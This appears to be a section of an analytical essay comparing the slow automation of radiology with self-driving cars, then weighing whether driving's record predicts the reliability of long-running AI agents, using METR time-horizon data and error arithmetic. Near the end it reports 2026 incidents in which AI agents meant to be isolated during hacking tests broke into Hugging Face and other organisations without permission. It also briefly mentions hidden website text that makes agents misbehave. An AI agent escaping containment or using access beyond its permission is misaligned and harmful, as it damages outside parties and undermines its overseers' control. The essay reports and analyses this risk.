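Self-driving combines serious mistakes, rare events, a small onboard computer and heavy regulation, so its record alone can't show which of these mattered most. Radiology, the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from X-rays and other scans, has only some of them. A scan is already a digital file, a data centre can spend minutes processing it, and the software doesn't have to control a vehicle. But a missed tumour can kill, patients can sue, and regulators must clear the software before anyone sells it. A famous forecast about radiology also failed.

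### Hinton's forecast and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalled that nobody objected, including the two other leading researchers on stage. A trainee doctor later wrote in The New Republic that such predictions had led at least a few acquaintances to choose other careers.

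The ten years ended in 2026. By then, the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10%, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. Of 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

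Hinton's advice was clearly bad, but these figures are weaker evidence about the software, because demand for scans also grew, with caseloads rising 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that his company's software saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of reports. In a ten-hour shift, that would allow about 11% more scans, less than half the growth in caseloads, so a hospital could use the software heavily and still need to hire more radiologists.

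In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together. This forecast is more defensible, but it would not have justified telling students to avoid the profession.

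### More than a thousand cleared products

American companies have regulatory permission to sell plenty of imaging software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 devices that use AI in its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* reported that 1,164 of the 1,524 devices listed at the end of the first quarter, or 76%, were for radiology. If that share held, the September list included about 1,230 radiology devices. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete.

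Companies won an average of 1.8 FDA authorisations a year for AI medical devices from 1995 to 2014 and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). But an authorisation only lets a company sell a device, and the list of authorisations does not record whether any hospital uses it.

AI use is harder to count, even in breast screening, where researchers have studied it most. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that AI is in use in some American clinics, Hungary and the Danish capital region. Germany uses it too, but Vara, a Berlin company that sells screening software there, has variously put its share of the national programme at roughly 50%, more than 50% and more than 60%. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears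 mammograms alone* pointed out the discrepancy.

### Moving a network to another hospital

One reason for slow adoption is that a network that tests well at one hospital may do worse at another. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They tested the networks on new X-rays from both places and from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1.

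| Training X-rays | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When the researchers combined the NIH and Mount Sinai test X-rays, the network trained on both scored 0.931. Much of this apparent improvement probably came from telling the hospitals apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones, so someone who ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the images, would score 0.861. Another network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two, using clues such as the markers that show left and right.

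To test the shortcut, the researchers built training sets in which one hospital had about ten times the other's rate of pneumonia. Networks trained on these sets scored better than networks trained on equal rates on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana.

The mixed test overstated the network's skill. The network scored 0.931 on that test but only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested separately at its own two hospitals. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than these, so the fall from 0.931 does not show that it lost skill there. The Indiana score is also imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

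The networks trained at a single hospital are better evidence of a real loss. On Mount Sinai's X-rays, the NIH network scored 0.107 lower than Mount Sinai's own network. Part of this gap may come from the labels, since different programs extracted the two hospitals' diagnoses from doctors' written reports.

An imaging model's performance can also fall within the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It scored 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, collected over a period that ended almost a year later. Jonas Muff, Vara's chief executive, warns that performance can drift with new machines, different working practices or a change in the ages of the women screened. A company that sells imaging software therefore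 has the same problem as a robotaxi company entering a new city.

### What the software saves a radiologist

Even software that works well may not save time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down by making them work out which detections are false.

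Suppose a tool looks for a disease present in 1% of scans, catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. In 1,000 scans, it will flag nine sick patients and 99 healthy ones. The tool may catch a case the radiologist would have missed, but the radiologist still reads all 1,000 scans and also has to spend time checking 108 flags.

American payment rules discourage hospitals from removing that work. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. It is also unclear who would be liable for a cancer that the software missed. But American rules can't explain why European screening programmes have kept two radiologists reading each mammogram.

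Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that automating one or two tasks just gives doctors more time for the others. That helps explain why the profession survived, but it provides little evidence about how well software reads a scan.

Software that drafts the whole report might save more time than software that flags findings, because the radiologist would edit the report instead of writing it. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reported in June that the FDA had not authorised any of the new drafting tools it described, though some American practices were already using them in research studies.

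### The Swedish screening trial

Breast screening offered a clearer way to save labour, because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and AI could make one of those readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to either the usual two readings or screening with AI support (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*).

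The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. About 90% of mammograms needed only one reading, which would cut the average from 2 readings per mammogram to about 1.1, a 45% reduction. The measured reduction was 44%.

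The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one. The table's detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and its other figures come from Gommers and colleagues.

| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
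| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The widely reported 12% fall in interval cancers amounts to 82 cases with AI support against 93 without it, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it only just succeeded. Showing this took more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up. Kalra and Paddock found the same difficulty in measuring road deaths.

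The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Sensitivity with AI support is

$$\frac{\text{found at screening}}{\text{found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}} = \frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\%$$

so every additional cancer found at screening raises it, whether or not finding that cancer helped the woman. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the others may be dangerous cancers caught a round earlier, which would be a real benefit. Others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Telling them apart will take longer than two years.

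Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, praised the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). He also noted that it covered only one country, one AI system and one type of machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. Zech and colleagues' results make that a serious limitation. But *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes similar gains in Denmark, where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings and reading work fell by a third. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

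Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, partly vindicates Hinton's narrower claim. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did, with a confidence interval of 93% to 104%. Although AI found about as many cancers as radiologists on this one task, programmes that adopted it still had radiologists reading.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

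Regulators have allowed software to work alone on a few narrow tasks. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in images of the retina. Four years later, the European Union cleared ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*.

Breast screening followed in September 2026, when Vara received European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms. A monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recalls, and if the figures move outside set limits, the site returns to having radiologists read every mammogram.

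The evidence behind the certificate is indirect. Vara cites PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. But The Next Web noted that radiologists in PRAIM read every mammogram and chose when to use the AI. The study therefore did not test how many cancers the software would miss in mammograms that no radiologist read.

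Vara's restriction resembles a robotaxi's operational design domain, since its software handles the easy cases and leaves the rest to people. The restriction is much easier to apply to scans, because a radiologist can read a doubtful mammogram the next day, while a car in doubt has to do something safe immediately. In both, the software must recognise which cases are beyond it. If it wrongly reports a mammogram as normal, a cancer may go unnoticed for years.

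No screening programme has to use the new mode, and Muff does not expect any to switch immediately. American radiologists have openly opposed such systems. Their two main societies asked the FDA to delay any approval route for autonomous AI until existing products were more widely used and their safety was documented, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

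### Comparing the two delays

If imaging was late without one of driving's difficulties, then a field can be late without it.

| Possible cause of delay | Driverless cars | AI that reads scans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaught errors can kill | Yes | Yes |
| Regulators and courts can stop it | Yes | Yes |
| Performance may drop at a new site | Yes | Yes |
| Computer must fit in a vehicle | Yes | No |
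| Answer needed in a fraction of a second | Yes | No |
| Software controls a moving machine | Yes | No |

The factors in the bottom three rows can't explain why medical imaging was late, though they may have added to the delay in self-driving cars. The top three could explain both delays. Chatbots, which spread quickly, had much less trouble with the first two.

Driving may even be ahead of medical imaging in performing the task without a human. Waymo provides hundreds of thousands of rides a week with nobody at the wheel, while breast screening programmes have only just gained the option of leaving mammograms unread by a human. If small computers and physical control were the main obstacles to automation, imaging, which has neither constraint, should have been automated first.

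But two cases are too few to show what caused the delays. Even if the table includes every cause, any of the seven combinations of the three shared causes could be responsible. The two delays could also have different causes. Rare events might have delayed self-driving cars, while radiologists might have kept their jobs because of payment rules and their other work. And both fields are well known because of failed forecasts, so they can't be used to estimate how often a field where errors are serious advances on time.

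The table seems to leave out a factor that distinguishes radiology from pathology, in which doctors diagnose disease from tissue samples. A wrong diagnosis in pathology can be just as harmful, and the FDA regulates AI devices in both fields, yet by the end of 2025 its pathology panel had reviewed only nine of the listed devices, compared with 1,094 for radiology. Pouyan Golshani, the radiologist who led the study behind GigHz's figures, suggests that radiology had a head start because its images were already digital and in common file formats. His study did not test that explanation, but usable data was also important in language and protein research.

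Comparisons within breast screening are more informative, because the disease, the images and often the software stay the same. AI advanced quickly where a radiologist still read every mammogram and slowly where nobody would. This suggests that the obstacle was either uncaught errors or the rules about them, but it doesn't show which, because regulators are strictest where nobody checks. Vara's certificate makes a better test possible. If a country now changes its guidelines to let mammograms go unread by a radiologist, and its clinics adopt the practice quickly with no rise in interval cancers, the rules were probably the main obstacle. If clinics hold back, or keep returning to human reading because of problems found in monitoring, reliability was probably the larger problem.

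## Whether the driving record applies to long-running AI agents

AI agents and mammograms that no radiologist reads both raise the question of when people can rely on work that nobody checks. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, and uses the result to choose the next one, sometimes for hours. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents.

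An agent resembles a self-driving car more than a chatbot does. Each action changes the situation it faces next, so mistakes can compound. People also want agents largely so that they don't have to watch every step. So if the driving record applies to any part of AI today, it should apply to agents.

### The case for a long wait

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents that others had announced. He meant agents that could replace an employee or an intern. He said these "just don't work" because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer well and didn't remember what people told them, though he already used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive.

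His ten-year estimate was a feeling rather than a calculation. He based it on about 15 years of watching people make AI forecasts and on his view that the remaining problems were difficult but solvable. The march of nines at Tesla supported the estimate but wasn't its only basis. He also remembered a project at OpenAI in which he tried to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents pressed keys more or less at random and earned rewards too rarely to learn. They first needed the knowledge in a language model, and nobody had a good enough one. The project is a fair warning about starting too early, but good enough language models now exist.

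In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) compared the mood in AI with that of the self-driving industry in 2018. He recalled his excitement that May, when Waymo ordered up to 62,000 minivans and he believed large-scale commercial use was close.

Coding agents have spread much faster than the comparison with self-driving cars implied. In March 2020, 22 months after the minivan order, Waymo suspended its small Phoenix service, in which most cars still had a person in the driver's seat. By November 2026, 22 months after Lee's article, professionals were using coding agents daily. Karpathy estimated that around 20 million people used the best commercial models for programming and mathematics, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. The comparison may still hold for agents whose work nobody checks, which are more like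 driverless cars.

Narayanan, the critic of Moravec's paradox, wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* with another computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor. They argued more broadly that organisations change slowly however capable the models are, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A bank might spend years deciding who is responsible for an agent's payments, even if the agent rarely gets one wrong. Better models would remove Karpathy's objections, but some of Narayanan and Kapoor's would remain.

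Karpathy's own figures give them some support. In the same October 2026 post, he estimated that about 6 billion people had barely used a language model and that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit. These are his guesses, but the general picture is plausible.

### The replies to the driving analogy

Patel's first objection to Karpathy was that self-driving developers spent much of their time on reliable perception and on enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar scenes, such as a person waving traffic along. Language and vision-language models now come with a good deal of both, so he argued that putting agents to work in a new field would be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but shouldn't take ten years.

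Karpathy granted that a special-purpose system may be harder to build than one that comes out of general training, but he was not fully convinced, because the models still made many mistakes and had gaps that nobody had mapped. The new-city comparison is also less encouraging than it seems, because Phoenix was still the only city that clearly counted for Christiano's bet nearly three years after Waymo opened its driverless service there.

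Patel also pointed out that desk work does not need an answer in a fraction of a second from a small onboard computer. Karpathy roughly agreed, though he expected some limits on speed once companies had to serve huge numbers of agents.

A stronger objection is that agents are cheaper to copy than robotaxis, since another robotaxi requires another car, while another session with a model requires only some computing time. Karpathy accepted this completely, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". Waymo needed years to build a fleet of about 4,000 cars, and a company with enough money can start 4,000 agents in an afternoon. But all 4,000 have the same weaknesses, and somebody still has to check their work, which starting more agents doesn't make any easier.

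Software also changes faster than cars, and AI may be speeding it up further. METR, the nonprofit behind the coding trials, examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

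Outsiders can't check this finding properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the finding.

Rapid change also makes reliability harder to establish. A developer that replaces its model every few months has to collect most of its evidence about reliability again, just as Waymo's older miles provide little evidence about a very different software release.

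In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi thought a decade "seems like an eternity" to wait for useful agents, and suggested that 2026 might be their real first year. He mainly objected that Karpathy expected AI to advance at about its past rate, even though investment had grown enormously and AI was already helping to develop AI.

Most of these replies don't refute Karpathy's last point about the comparison with driving. He asked what the agent equivalent would be of people putting a cone on a Waymo to stop it. It could be hidden text on a website that makes a visiting agent give up or misbehave. He also expected agents to have their own versions of insurance disputes and hidden human helpers.

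### How far Karpathy changed his mind

The day after the interview came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) distinguished two meanings of "agent". He wrote that agents that replace a person and keep learning on the job were certainly not arriving in 2025, but that coding agents that are good at running tools in a loop were already here.

Karpathy soon changed his view of coding agents. By January 2026 he was programming mostly in English, and he thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In a February post that Willison (2026) quoted, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He still said they needed human judgement and oversight, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable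 now that AI agents actually work*.

Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic hires OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy to build next-generation Claude AI models*. He has had an interest in the company's success when making later statements, but he had changed his mind before he took the job.

By October Karpathy was describing groups of agents that did in weeks what might take leading experts years. He thought only about 5,000 people had access to such systems. Wallstreetcn's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂* explains why he thinks everyone else sees so much less. Most people can't use the best models and never give a model a big enough problem. The models are also best at work that a computer can check automatically, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, needs a clear signal of success.

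Karpathy reversed his judgement of coding agents within months. In these statements he did not withdraw his ten-year forecast, which runs until 2035, for an agent that can do an employee's whole job. But his explanation now relies more on whether work can be checked than on nines of reliability, which brings him closer to Christiano's position in 2023.

### How small errors spoil a long task

Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a task, gets each step right 99% of the time, and fails if any step is wrong. Its chance of success is

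$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

An agent that sounds nearly perfect therefore fails almost two times in three. Now suppose that it tests its work after each step and catches and corrects nine errors in ten. Only one step in 1,000 goes wrong and stays wrong, so the chance of success becomes

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

Checking its work makes a mostly useless agent fairly good, even with no improvement in the underlying model. For work that agents can test, this is the main reason to expect them to avoid the long delay that self-driving cars have had.

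A second round of checks would raise success to 99% if it also caught nine in ten of the remaining errors, but it might catch almost none. If the agent missed an error in the first round because it misunderstood the request, it will probably miss the error again for the same reason. A human reviewer or a differently trained model is more useful in that case, provided they don't share the misunderstanding.

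The calculation may overstate the chance of failure in real work, because many errors do no harm and an agent may notice others later. It may also understate that chance, because one early mistake can make every later step more likely to fail.

Errors that affect other people's systems need a separate count. Suppose five of the 100 steps act outside the agent's own workspace, such as by sending a payment. Without checks, about 4.9% of runs would include at least one bad outside action. A company running 10,000 such tasks a day would have about 490 bad runs daily. Catching nine in ten of these errors before the agent acts would cut this to about 50, which might still be far too many. Cheap copies of the agent make this worse because they multiply the chances to do harm.

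### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures how long a task agents can handle. People first do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the human time. In its usual form, the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent runs for 16 hours. It may finish much sooner.

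In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was 4 hours, according to Naam. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, these two values make $\beta$ equal to 1, and the same curve gives horizons for higher success rates.

| Success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours |
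| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and a few faulty tasks in the test set could change them a lot. Still, they show why the same agent can look both astonishing and unreliable. The top row matters to people who can check the result and try again, while the bottom row matters to anyone who wants an agent to manage a company's bank account unsupervised.

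According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled about every four months in METR's earlier results. If the curve kept its shape, the 99% horizon would grow from 10 minutes to 4 hours in about a year and a half. For tasks of a fixed length, each additional nine of reliability would take about 13 months. Karpathy guessed that each nine took about two years at Tesla, so on this trend agents would become reliable nearly twice as fast as his cars did.

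### What the horizons leave out

The trend is less regular than it looks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes models' rapid progress through the shorter range a poor guide to later progress. Growth beyond 30 minutes is better evidence, because Fithian found that difficulty there does rise almost steadily with the logarithm of human time.

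As models improved, METR also ran out of tasks that could test them, and it warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated evaluations. According to Newsroom America, these added more open-ended and much longer tasks, and some capabilities kept growing exponentially.

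The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised, and that researchers would need to do much more of this work. Results from two tasks can't establish a general limit, but they fit Karpathy's explanation that models advance fastest where a computer can check the answer.

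Data from ordinary work pose the biggest challenge to the horizons. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds on tasks of different lengths inside their own companies. From these figures, Naam calculated an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. By his count, horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI ability were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

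Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Another part comes from the extrapolation, since OpenAI's 16 minutes is only 15 times shorter than the 4 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview. The expert's speed could explain most of that remaining difference. However, OpenAI's staff were probably using stronger models by October, so the true gap is likely to be larger.

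A constant gap would only delay the trend, and even a 33-fold gap would delay it by only about five doublings, or 20 months at the benchmark's pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and researchers probably give better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. But a gap between a demo and a product would look like this, and the internal data are more relevant to the question than any benchmark.

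### Scoring agents against driving

How much agents resemble self-driving cars depends on whether someone can undo their work. Reversible work includes drafting a report or changing a copy of a program that nobody uses yet. Work on outside systems includes paying bills, writing to customers and changing a live database. The table scores agents 0 where they are unlike driving, 1 where they are partly like it and 2 where they are much like it. These scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

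| Feature that slowed driving | Reversible work | Work on outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaught errors do serious harm | 0 | 2 |
| Rare events | 1 | 2 |
| Shortage of suitable training data | 1 | 1 |
| Physical skill | 0 | 0 |
| Small onboard computer | 0 | 0 |
| Little value until nobody need watch | 0 | 1 |
| Law and public tolerance | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 14 | 2 | 7 |

Rare events affect both kinds of work, but on reversible work they usually lead only to a bad draft. Training data scores 1 in both columns because the web is full of finished text and code but has few complete records of someone doing a long project, including the wrong turns and recoveries. Developers can create such records by letting agents practise on tasks with automatic tests. This is easier than having cars learn from real crashes, though it helps less with work that has no test.

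Partial automation is already very useful for reversible work such as coding. When an agent acts on outside systems, a person can approve only the risky actions, which in the earlier example means five steps instead of 100. This is much better than supervising a car for a whole trip, but it can still fail, because someone who has approved 200 correct payments may barely look at the next one.

The totals should not be treated as measurements, because they weight every feature equally. Medical imaging was slow even though it needed neither physical control nor a small computer, so the zeros for those two features are weak grounds for optimism about outside systems. The first row probably matters most, and the two kinds of work score at opposite ends of the scale there.

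### The 2026 break-ins and the pauses

When containment fails, work that was meant to be reversible can affect outside systems. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also broken into several organisations without permission during badly configured tests.

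The incidents are good evidence that agents' errors can harm outsiders before anyone notices. They also resemble the Wuhan breakdown, in which many machines with the same software failed at the same time. Finding out what happened also takes a lot of work. According to Business Today, Karpathy wrote in October that people were still doing the "archeology" of the Hugging Face incident.

Nobody can calculate how often agents do this, because the companies have not published how many hours their agents work. Crash reports without mileage have the same problem. The agents were also taking hacking tests, which are not typical office work.

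These failures are in one way more worrying than most crashes, because making the agents more reliably skilled would not fix the problem and might increase the damage. Uber's car hit Elaine Herzberg because its software could not work out what she was doing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were highly capable, but they used their skills where they had no permission. Developers need a separate record of how reliably agents stay within their limits, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

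The reaction was strong but brief compared with reactions in self-driving. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, then, after further incidents, announced a wider pause in September and shelved a planned release. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier testing and training, and its chief executive called for a slower pace across the industry. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) reports sensing "fear and dread bordering on panic" under a friendly surface at an October conference of AI researchers, executives and campaigners.

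Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had nevertheless released two new models by late November. He also lists more hacking incidents and a call by senators for action. After Cruise lost its permits, it never again carried passengers without a driver. AI developers need no such permit for most products, so the companies decided when to pause and when to resume. Law and public tolerance therefore score only 1 for outside systems. A break-in that injured people, say by disabling a hospital, could quickly raise that score to 2.

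### Predictions that separate the two views

Both sides expect agents to write more code, so an increase wouldn't show which side is right. The table lists three results for the end of 2028 on which their predictions should differ. The first row starts from the 16 minutes that Naam calculated for OpenAI in October 2026.

| Measure | If driving is a good guide | If it is a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
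| 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI | about 70 minutes, doubling once a year | about 24 hours, doubling every four months |
| Time to cut serious faults per hour of unchecked work tenfold | two years or more | about 13 months |
| Payments and changes to live systems | a person still approves most of them | agents make most of them alone, with no rise in serious faults |

The first row is the easiest to check if OpenAI keeps publishing its figures and doesn't change the method. A result under two hours would clearly favour the driving view, and one over ten hours would clearly count against it. The second row needs data that companies don't yet publish, including how many hours their agents work unchecked. The third row needs the condition about faults because a company can remove its reviewers to save money long before its agents are reliable enough to work without them.

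If people still approve most payments in 2028, the agents may still make too many mistakes, as Karpathy's argument from driving implies, or they may be reliable but organisations slow to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A bank could test this by letting agents propose payments without making them, then counting the serious errors that human approvers caught and missed. If the agents made almost no serious errors over a large number of payments and the bank still required approval, reliability would not be the obstacle.

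Forecasts of full automation are less useful for this purpose. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. The median forecast for full automation from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was 2040. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, driving will have been a bad guide to at least one very demanding kind of desk work. If it isn't, that won't show driving was a good guide, because Erdil's doubts are mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power.

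Based on the scores, by the end of 2028 agents will probably do most routine programming where tests can catch their mistakes, while people still approve most large payments and most changes to systems that hold personal data.
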